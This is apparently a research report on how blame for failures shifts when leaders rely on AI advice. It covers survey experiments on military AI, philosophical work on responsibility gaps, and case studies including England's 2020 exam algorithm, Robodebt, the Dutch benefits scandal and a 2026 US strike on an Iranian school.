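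A leader may be able to use both a general and an AI as political cover. An AI's recommendation would probably reach a head of government through a general who had endorsed it, so the leader could cite the general in public and keep the AI's analysis on file. The general would also have cover, since he could point to the AI if the leader blamed him.

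## When military AI contributes to a mistake, whom does the public blame?

When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the public still blames humans, but it seems to blame the operator less and the commander more. In survey experiments, Americans blamed drone operators less as the drone's autonomy increased. Respondents in the United States, Japan and Germany held a general more responsible for a war crime when he had sent an AI pilot than when he had sent a human one. These results suggest that leaders can't rely on military AI to shield them from blame for a failure.

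However, the experiments measured blame for operators, soldiers and a general, not for a president or minister. They also mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone has launched them. Someone who uses such a weapon delegates decisions to it, whereas a leader who follows an AI's advice still makes the decision. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about who deserves the blame for what autonomous machines do, and their arguments help show which results might also apply to a leader.

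### Operators and soldiers

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much autonomy a drone had and asked respondents how much they blamed its operator when a mistake killed civilians. Respondents blamed the operator less as the drone's autonomy increased.

Participants trusted the system's reliability about equally whether a human or the machine was in control, so blame probably fell because the operator was not in control, not because participants thought the machine was better or worse at the job. If so, a leader who only takes an AI's advice should expect little reduction in blame, because the leader still fully controls the decision.

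An operator is a subordinate who usually did not choose the weapon, the mission or the degree of autonomy. A head of government may have chosen all three, or appointed the people who did. People could therefore reasonably excuse the operator, who had little control, and blame the leader for delegating control to the AI.

*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) reports a similar pattern for soldiers. Participants blamed soldiers who caused harm themselves more than soldiers who had handed their duties to autonomous robots. They also blamed drivers more than users of self-driving cars. Participants redirected blame towards others when the humans were less involved in the harm or did not know about the programming that had led to it.

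A head of government can often say truthfully that nobody told them how a system worked. If ignorance reduces blame for leaders as it did for soldiers and drivers, leaders have another reason not to ask. But the public may be less forgiving of a leader who didn't know, because a leader could order an inquiry, while a soldier has little power to investigate the software.

*Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, a University of Houston thesis, seems to contradict these findings. It concludes that people tend to blame the human for unintended civilian harm, whatever the level of automation. Both results can be true if automation reduces the operator's blame but leaves it higher than the machine's. To use invented numbers, respondents might give the operator 8 points of blame for a mistake with a remote-controlled drone, but give the operator 5 and the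 machine 3 when the drone is autonomous. If the results do conflict, Zwald and colleagues' three experiments on a representative sample deserve more weight.

### The general who sent the machine

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) measured blame one level higher in the chain of command. Respondents read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is an experienced human in one version and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other. Respondents rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general separately, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

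The table shows how much the average ratings differed between the two versions, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.

| Country | Respondents | AI pilot, compared with human pilot | General who sent the AI, compared with general who sent the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 less responsible | 0.58 more responsible |
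| Japan | 87 | 0.80 less responsible | 0.70 more responsible |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 less responsible | 0.73 more responsible |
| All three | 307 | 0.89 less responsible | 0.65 more responsible |

A difference of 0.65 is substantial. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen respondent who read about the AI would hold the general more responsible than one who read about the human pilot about 68 per cent of the time. American and German respondents clearly held the general responsible (an average rating above the middle of the scale) only when he had sent the AI, while Japanese respondents held him responsible in both versions.

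Respondents also held the AI itself responsible, though less than the human pilot. With the AI as pilot, the general's responsibility rating was higher by roughly as much as the pilot's was lower, so the average of the two was about the same in both versions. Respondents rated each on a separate scale, so they could have blamed one more without blaming the other less.

Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command when an AI is involved. Their data support this only when the general who sent the AI is compared with a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. A general deciding whether to send an AI or a human pilot would care how much blame he himself would get in each case, and people blamed the general more when he sent the AI.

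The result therefore supports the tentative view that a human adviser or subordinate protects a leader from blame better than a machine does. A human pilot who decides to kill surrendering soldiers has himself committed a crime, and the public can blame him for it.

Kneer and Christen consider their findings consistent with those of Feier and colleagues, but in Feier's puzzle game an algorithm gave clearer protection from blame than a person did. The kind of failure may explain the difference. A human subordinate may absorb more blame than a machine for an atrocity, but not for an honest mistake. Most failures that follow AI advice would be honest mistakes, so Kneer and Christen's result is weaker evidence about such failures than it first appears.

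Their story also includes no one above the general, so it can't show whether people would blame a president too. They might blame no one above the officer who sent the aircraft. A leader who personally follows an AI's recommendation to attack is more like the general, because both chose to rely on the machine. But the leader also approved the particular target, which the general did not.

*Is Morality a Convenience?*, a newer survey experiment on the programme of an April 2026 conference, concerns how Americans' sense of threat affects their views of moral responsibility for civilian casualties in AI-enabled warfare. It may help show when the public cares about responsibility. If people who feel threatened demand less accountability, leaders would have the least need to protect themselves from blame in the wars that the public considers most necessary.

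### Accepting responsibility in advance

If voters reward executives for accepting blame, as Miller and Reeves found, a government might promise, before using an autonomous weapon, that a named official will take responsibility for any mistakes. This promise seems to address an existing objection, since about 53 per cent of people who opposed such weapons in a 2020 Ipsos poll agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable.

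*Algorithmic Aversion?* tested this with 999 American citizens. They read about a commander in a UN-authorised counterinsurgency operation who could send either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone, then chose the drone they preferred. The five versions of the story differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in who would be responsible if civilians died. Telling respondents that military commanders would be responsible did not measurably increase support for the autonomous drone.

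Perhaps respondents already assumed that the commander would be responsible, as many of Kneer and Christen's respondents did, so the promise added nothing. They may also have doubted that anyone would keep it. With about 200 people reading each version, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. It measured support for a weapon before anybody had died, so it does not show how a prior promise affects blame afterwards.

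Accuracy mattered much more. Support shifted quickly towards the autonomous drone when it was even slightly less likely than the remote-controlled one to hit the wrong target. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment in which information about this risk affected support in similar ways in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

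A government that can show its system is accurate might therefore gain support before an attack and, as the mock jurors' verdicts on radiologists suggest, some protection from blame afterward. But the same reputation could increase the blame on a leader who overrode the system and was wrong.

The public also distinguishes between weapons that act alone and software that advises. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, among them decision support for lethal force, lethal force with a human in the loop and fully autonomous lethal force. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who thought machines should never make life-and-death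 decisions objected mainly to that use, and much less to military AI in general.

A leader who takes an AI's advice on a strike should therefore face less moral objection than one who sends an autonomous weapon. But the public probably accepts advice more readily because a human still decides, and people can then blame that human for a mistake. If Zwald and colleagues' result applies to leaders, more autonomy would reduce the blame they face for a mistake, but they would have to use a kind of weapon that the public dislikes.

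### Does anyone deserve the blame?

The philosophical dispute begins with the principle that people deserve blame only for what they could control. A driver who has her car checked regularly is not to blame if a wheel comes off and causes a crash. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this principle to machines that learn. Their behaviour changes in ways that their makers and users cannot fully predict, so sometimes no human has enough control to deserve blame. It also seems to make little sense to blame the machine. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

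Robert Sparrow extended the argument to war in 2007, using the case that Kneer and Christen later turned into their experiment. An AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and Sparrow asks who could fairly be held responsible for the crime. He thinks the programmers can't be, because the system learns and makes choices they did not specify. He also excuses the commanding officer, who could not control those choices after sending the aircraft. He compares blaming either to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He rules out the machine too, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine can't suffer. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, Sparrow concludes that states should not use such weapons.

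If Sparrow is right, a leader who sent an autonomous weapon could honestly deny being at fault for its crime. The excuse is much weaker when an AI has only given advice. Suppose software wrongly identifies an apartment block as a command post, and a president orders a strike on it. The president may have had no way to detect the error, but did control whether the strike took place. At most, Sparrow's argument could excuse the president for not knowing about the error, and only if reasonable questions would not have exposed it.

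Sparrow's critics argue that the officer and the leader remain responsible even in his own example. *The Soldier's Share* (2023), an article in the Journal of Military Ethics, argues that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. On this view, the weapon is a tool, and the people who use it must answer for what it does. A commander may be unable to predict which mistake such a weapon will make, but chooses to use it knowing that it is unpredictable.

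Legal scholars have looked for doctrines that would support this conclusion in court. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes two that the legal scholar Neha Jain suggested. Under innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through someone who isn't responsible, such as a young child, is guilty of it. Under command responsibility, superiors answer for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Innocent agency fits a leader who deliberately uses a machine to commit an atrocity, but not one who makes a mistake. The "should have known" standard is a greater threat to a leader trying to avoid blame, because it makes deliberate ignorance a poor defence.

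Armed forces already share responsibility among ranks. According to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the political theorist Marcus Schulzke argues that civilian and military leaders share responsibility for human soldiers' conduct because they limit what soldiers can do. He would hold leaders accountable for autonomous weapons in the same way, to the extent that they failed to do what was necessary to prevent harm.

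Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who favours autonomous weapons, accepts that they can leave a gap in criminal accountability but doubts that the gap is unique to them. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a human soldier who kills civilians by accident has not committed one either. In Heller's view, the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable. She also rejects a simple comparison between human and machine errors. Programmers choose the settings, workers label the data, software proposes the targets and officers approve them, so an error usually comes from people and software together.

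Bo's argument applies directly to AI advice, since decision-support software can propose targets in much the same way as an autonomous weapon selects them. The similarity ends when someone uses force. If she is right, a leader's explanation that the AI got it wrong would be incomplete, because people chose the data, the settings and how much checking to do.

The same complexity could still help the leader politically through responsibility diffusion, in which people feel less responsible, or are held less responsible, when several people or systems contribute to a decision. An inquiry that has to divide responsibility for an error among a supplier, an intelligence agency and a military staff may never reach a clear finding about the leader. Kneer and Christen cite work by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who use the term "public accountability gap" for cases where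 citizens cannot get an explanation for a public body's decision. A leader might benefit from that gap even if everyone agreed that the leader was morally responsible.

### Blame without a fair target

In 2016, John Danaher accepted that responsibility gaps can arise and argued that people want to punish someone whenever an agent causes serious harm. If an autonomous machine causes the harm and no human is at fault, the public wants to punish someone but has no fitting target. Danaher called this a retribution gap. He feared that people would blame someone unfairly, and that frustration could eventually weaken their trust in the law.

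Kneer and Christen's results fit Danaher's psychological claim, since their respondents assigned as much responsibility overall when the pilot was an AI as when it was human. A leader would therefore probably find "nobody was at fault" a poor defence. The public would look for somebody to blame, and the leader would benefit only if it blamed someone else. Danaher also warned that manufacturers and users could exploit this tendency by deliberately directing blame at the machine. Kneer and Christen consider the danger serious because so many of their respondents were willing to blame a machine.

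However, people still blamed the general even though they were willing to blame the machine. The psychology is also less settled than Danaher's argument requires. Kneer and Christen point to research suggesting that people punish partly to influence future behaviour, not only to make wrongdoers suffer. If so, a government might satisfy some of the public by withdrawing the system or replacing its supplier.

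The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish predicts that a person will get the blame. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the people behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

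Zwald and colleagues found that operators received less blame as the machine took over, which counts against a strong version of this idea. A weaker version is still possible, in which operators receive more blame than their limited control justifies. The Houston thesis is consistent with this version, as is the possibility that officials and investigators treat operators more harshly than survey respondents do.

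Elish's idea suggests that using AI could either shield a leader from blame or expose them to it. In a long chain of command, the human nearest the system might be an analyst who passed on its recommendation, and a leader could blame the analyst for not checking it. But if the recommendation goes straight to a president, who has ten minutes to approve a strike, the president is the nearest human. The president then has formal control but little ability to check the advice, which is the position Elish describes. A leader who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to keep several officials between themselves and the system.

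### Leaders who feel less responsible

The political theorist Toni Erskine worries that relying on AI will make states, political leaders and military leaders feel that their moral duties, including the duty to show restraint in deciding whether to go to war, have passed to the machine. She calls this the risk of misplaced responsibility. She argues that current AI systems are not moral agents, meaning that nobody can reasonably expect them to do the right thing or to bear blame for failing to.

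A leader who sincerely thinks that the system has made the decision may stop asking whether the war is necessary, even if they expect the public to blame them in full. Erskine's concern is therefore closer to the reduced sense of responsibility that Aschauer and colleagues measured in managers than to political cover. Reduced responsibility and political cover can reinforce each other, since a leader who feels blameless may defend the decision more convincingly.

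Military ethicists also worry that soldiers might take less care if they can blame their tools. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee Australian officers watch filmed encounters and decide whether to shoot. Some clips included labels like those AI software produces, which identified people and objects, sometimes wrongly. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes. This is some evidence against the idea that people defer whenever they can blame a machine, but the experiment didn't measure blame and the labels didn't recommend shooting. A head of government also usually can't see the target, and so has less evidence to check the AI's account against.

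Leaders who avoid AI to keep their responsibility clear may still deserve blame. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, argues that a commander can be at fault for refusing a more precise AI-enabled option when the familiar human process would foreseeably harm more people. On that view, some of the extra blame for overriding an AI would be fair when the system was known to be better and the leader had no good reason to reject its advice. A leader who had evidence that the recommendation was wrong would not deserve that extra blame, but would have to convince the public that the evidence predated the decision.

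## Have governments blamed algorithms after real failures?

Governments have occasionally blamed an algorithm after a failure, but in the best-known cases leaders more often cited human advice, accepted collective responsibility or denied fault. Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" for England's exam grades in 2020. Scott Morrison defended his part in an unlawful Australian debt scheme by citing his department's advice. The Dutch cabinet resigned over false accusations of benefit fraud. After American missiles killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school in February 2026, critics asked about AI's role, while the defence secretary insisted that humans make the decisions.

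No head of government is known to have followed an AI's advice in any of these cases. The software awarded grades, calculated debts, selected families for checks or helped officers prepare a target list. The cases are therefore evidence of what leaders say when a system used several levels below them contributes to a failure.

### England's exam grades

England's government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, replaced them with a statistical model. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Except for small groups, the model calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from its past results, and assigned them in rank order. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore receive a lower grade than the teacher had estimated. When A-level results were released on 13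 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the results "robust" that day. Four days later, after protests, the government and Ofqual let pupils keep their teachers' estimates.

On 26 August, Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The model did what Ofqual had designed it to do, although the phrase suggests software that had changed unintentionally. In March, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told Parliament's Education Committee that the regulator had first advised holding socially distanced exams, and that Williamson had decided to cancel them.

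The officials faced consequences for the failure sooner than the politicians did. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned the day before Johnson's remark. On the day of the remark, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, would leave because Johnson wanted new official leadership. Williamson kept his post for another year. The phrase "mutant algorithm" is unlikely to explain any of this, because Johnson had a large majority and used the phrase only after he had abandoned the grades.

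### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme that demanded repayments from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had correctly claimed benefits. The scheme treated the difference as a debt unless the person could disprove it. The government agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts.

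The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission focused on the people who had approved and defended the debt calculation. Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, took the proposal to cabinet in 2015 as social services minister. Officials had first advised that the scheme needed new legislation, but the cabinet proposal said that it did not. The Commission found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. He rejected the finding and said he had been entitled to rely on his department.

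This is a clear example of a politician using advice as political cover, although the advice came from people. The Commission still blamed Morrison because he had not asked an obvious question. That is some evidence that ignorance can increase a leader's blame, at least from a judge with the power to obtain documents. But the finding came eight years after the decision and a year after Morrison lost office, from an inquiry set up by a government his opponents led. He apologised to Parliament for the scheme as prime minister in 2020 and stayed in office until the 2022 election.

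### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of childcare benefits, sometimes because of a missing signature. A self-learning risk model helped select the applications that officials checked, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory. Officials, not the model, ordered the repayments, under an all-or-nothing reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

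*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, criticised ministers, the tax authority, Parliament and the courts. In January 2021, Prime Minister Mark Rutte said the whole system had failed rather than blaming the software, and his entire cabinet resigned.

The resignation did Rutte little political harm. An election was already due in March, his party came first, and he remained prime minister. This fits Miller and Reeves's finding that voters reward executives who accept responsibility, though the pandemic dominated that campaign and could explain the result. Rutte also accepted responsibility for a failure of the whole system, which spread the blame so widely that no single minister bore much more of it than the others.

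### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 satellite images showed a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

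Reported death tolls range from 150 to 180, but the best-supported figure is about 157, including at least 120 children. Iran announced 168 deaths in early March. The breakdown in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) lists 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents, which adds up to only 150. DeCamp (2026) writes in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that the prosecutor in Minab revised the total to 156 in April, including 120 pupils. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and treats 168 as the upper limit.

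The two later counts differ by one, but they do not cover exactly the same people, because the prosecutor included a teacher's unborn child. Some higher figures are early, such as the "at least 175" The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave on 11 March. Reports of 168 dead children appear to mistakenly give Iran's figure for everyone killed as the number of children.

### What the software did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the main software that US forces use to plan strikes. A Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes it as combining more than 150 data inputs into a single picture for commanders. It can also suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. The system uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

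Accounts of Claude's part in the campaign differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude as a model that scans and summarises documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither says what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab site.

The error that led to the strike predated the software's role in the campaign. American records still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards and nobody corrected the database. Centcom, which commands American forces in the Middle East, then fed the site into Maven along with other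 potential targets, and it came out among the targets recommended for the first day.

Maven therefore passed on a human mistake, but it may also have made the mistake harder to catch. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Centcom staff had relied too much on its AI. Those staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If the officials are right, this was automation bias, because the staff trusted the software to do a check it did not do. Their account does not suggest that anyone followed Maven to avoid blame.

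The same officials listed causes unrelated to AI. The White House wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90 per cent, which left Centcom with one specialist instead of ten. No member of those teams reviewed the school site.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. A person familiar with its work told Bloomberg that the company has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines old intelligence and flags reasons to reject a target.

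### What American leaders said

President Trump mainly responded by denying or doubting that American forces had hit the school. He first suggested that Iran was to blame. In June, he said, "I don't think it was us," according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* quotes another remark from that month, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." In July, he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

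Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, within a week of the strike, that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Bloomberg's sources say some Pentagon staff knew this within hours.

Air Force Times reports that 46 senators wrote early on to demand an explanation of the strike. At about the same time, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime. When journalists asked Hegseth's office whether AI had played a part, it referred them to Centcom, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

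Hegseth later told a Senate committee, speaking about military AI in general, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A Pentagon official added that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with "the human operator and the chain of command" and not with the software. This is the opposite of blaming the algorithm, but it doesn't specify who is responsible, since the chain of command runs from the crew that launches a missile up to the president. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

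### What remains unconfirmed

The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026, so the claim that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike still rests on unnamed officials. Hegseth announced the investigation in March. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that a general from outside Centcom was leading it and that Hegseth promised to share the truth "when we have it". In September, Bloomberg's sources said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the findings until after the elections. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru, relaying an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed.

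Reports also conflict about how complete the inquiry is. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a CNN story from July, says the last phase had not begun. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says the same CNN story was about a delayed intelligence review. The command investigation may have been nearly finished while a separate intelligence review had stalled, but no official has said so.

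It is also unclear whether Centcom carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

### What it cost them

Hegseth has come under heavy pressure, but most of it concerns the war as a whole. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach him that cited the school along with other alleged abuses. On 10 November, the House stopped the resolution by voting 211 to 204 to send it to a committee (Kime, 2026, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*). Hegseth said he stood behind every operation listed in the resolution (Alaska Native News, *Jeffries Dragged for ‘Serious Leadership Problem’ as Hegseth Impeachment Bid Falls*).

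The Republicans had lost both houses of Congress a week earlier. Dunlop and Acayan report in *Pressure mounts on US defense chief after Republican election rout* that Vice President Vance blamed the war for the defeat and Trump called this "largely true". They attribute voters' anger to rising prices, especially for energy, so the result is weak evidence of how voters judged the strike on the school.

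444's *A Fehér Ház tagadja, hogy Rubio és Hegseth is dobbantana* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the BBC, says Trump was considering replacing General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Centcom, both of whom had advised on the war. If Trump dismissed either man, that would support the idea that leaders find a human adviser easier to blame than a program, but the report relies on unnamed sources and does not connect the possible dismissal to Minab.

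### Why didn't officials blame the AI?

In the first weeks after the strike, critics suggested that AI was a cause, while unnamed sources close to the military pointed to human error. The facts partly explain this disagreement. Albergotti's sources said in March that analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake because even an internet search could have revealed the school. The outdated record was a human error, but Bloomberg's later account makes it hard to blame only humans. If staff skipped a check because they expected Maven to do it, the failure was theirs, but it would not have happened in that way without Maven. The facts can't explain Trump's denials, which contradicted what the Pentagon's own investigators had reportedly believed since March.

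Officials may have wanted to protect the AI programme. The Pentagon had made Maven central to its operations within about a year, under a $1.3 billion contract, and several former senior officers now work for Palantir. A defence secretary who blamed AI for the strike would have condemned a system his forces still used every day.

However, the Pentagon was also in a legal battle with Anthropic, and Hegseth had called the company's chief executive an "ideological lunatic". Blaming Claude would have damaged an opponent, yet Hegseth isn't reported to have done it. He may have lacked evidence, or he may have seen that criticising Claude would lead to questions about Maven. He also had a more personal reason to say little about causes, because an honest list would include his staff cuts. Protecting Maven is a plausible motive, but no document or testimony establishes it, and outside observers would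 find it hard to distinguish from Hegseth protecting himself.

The law best explains the wording of the official statements. It makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties whatever technology they use, so "the AI chose the target" would be no defence. Saying so could even be an admission of breaching Pentagon policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. A commander could still answer that relying on Maven was reasonable, without claiming that Maven had made the decision. The law would allow this form of political cover, but the commander would be using it in an investigation, not in a public speech.

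The law does not explain the silence, though. Commanders had the same basic duty to protect civilians in August 2021, when an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Pentagon accepted responsibility for that strike in less than a month.

The difference may also arise because leaders are readier to blame software they no longer need. Johnson had already abandoned the exam grading algorithm when he blamed it, while the Pentagon still depended on Maven. This is a guess from two cases, and Robodebt doesn't fit it very well, since Morrison didn't blame software even after the scheme had ended.

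### Did the blame move to the analysts?

Some of the blame for Minab shifted to intelligence analysts, mainly through anonymous briefings, though later reporting partly cleared them. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. That puts the fault well below Hegseth, but on a group so large that no individual has to answer for it.

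The 2019 note then showed that at least one analyst had noticed the change. An American official told the Associated Press that the discovery had not spread far enough among agencies, which suggests a fault in the system. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, blamed the command, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the old database, responded to questions by describing its analysts' work as thorough.

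Critics outside the military mostly blamed those higher up. In his resolution, Massie accused Hegseth of dismantling civilian protection and removing senior military lawyers before the strike. United Nations investigators held the United States at fault and wrote that its failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". If Elish's "moral crumple zone" described the case, the people nearest the software would have taken most of the public blame, but they have not. The final report could still shift the blame to them, because officials have described the disaster as an accumulation of small decisions, and junior staff make most small decisions.

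### Failures that never become scandals

Famous cases like these probably understate how often software advice gives leaders political cover, because successful cover prevents a scandal. Suppose governments make 100 bad decisions on the advice of software, and in 80 of them the advice on file satisfies the press and the opposition, so nobody investigates. Researchers would then study the other 20 and find leaders in trouble in every one. They might conclude that cover never works, although it worked in 80 of the 100 cases.

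Secrecy makes the problem worse for military decisions. If an American strike killed three people in a remote village, a brief internal review might find that the officer had reasonably relied on a Maven recommendation. Nobody outside the command would know that the recommendation had protected the officer. Even for Minab, the unpublished report may contain officers' statements that they trusted the system, and those statements may help them.

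## Would political cover make a leader question AI advice less?

Political cover would give a leader a reason to question AI advice less, but no experiment has shown leaders doing so. The main experiments on how officials, soldiers and the public rely on algorithms neither varied nor measured blame. In the clearest of them, most people who had evidence against a recommendation rejected it, whether it came from a machine or a person. A head of government seldom has such evidence and must ask somebody for it, so the main danger is that a leader with political cover doesn't ask.

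### Belief, inability and protection

A leader who accepts an AI's recommendation without testing it may believe it is right. Another may have doubts but lack the time or knowledge to check them. A third may have doubts and the time to check them, but prefer not to because the recommendation offers protection from blame if the decision fails. All three would make the same decision, so observers can't tell the leader's reason from the decision alone.

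People often defer to machines without thinking about blame. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. Established practice favoured the automated settings, and a crew with seconds to decide could go along with the machine without wanting protection from blame.

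The table lists predictions about how deference changes under different conditions. They follow from the definitions of the motives, and no single study has tested them together.

| Why the leader doesn't question the advice | The recommendation will become public | The leader gets more time and staff | The leader privately learns that the system often errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the system | No change | Little change | Less deference |
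| Inability to check | No change | Less deference | Unclear, since the leader still can't tell which advice is wrong |
| Protection from blame | More deference | Little change | Little change while critics still respect the system |

The clearest way to distinguish blame avoidance from automation bias is to vary whether officials expect the AI's recommendation to become public. A recommendation that stays secret can't excuse anyone in public, but secrecy shouldn't affect automation bias, which covers both misplaced belief in the AI and failure to check it. Suppose 60 of 100 officials accept a flawed recommendation when they expect it to become public, but only 45 of another 100 accept it when they expect it to stay secret. The wish for protection from blame would then explain about 15 of the 60 acceptances.

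The test has weaknesses. People who know that others are watching may check the advice more carefully, which would reduce automation bias in the public group and hide some of the deference meant to avoid blame. A leader who defers to avoid private regret, a motive that McLaughlin and Spiess consider, would defer just as much in secret, and the test would wrongly count this as automation bias. The secrecy must also be believable, because a president who expects classified advice to reach a committee of inquiry after a disaster would treat it as public.

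### What happens when others can see?

The closest experiment to this test found the opposite of what a theory of political cover predicts. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. 30 per cent of them would be offered a second job at double the pay, based partly on a personnel specialist's ratings. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

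Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases when their reliance on it was private and 26.2 per cent when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent, although they knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on their likely accuracy in the same task.

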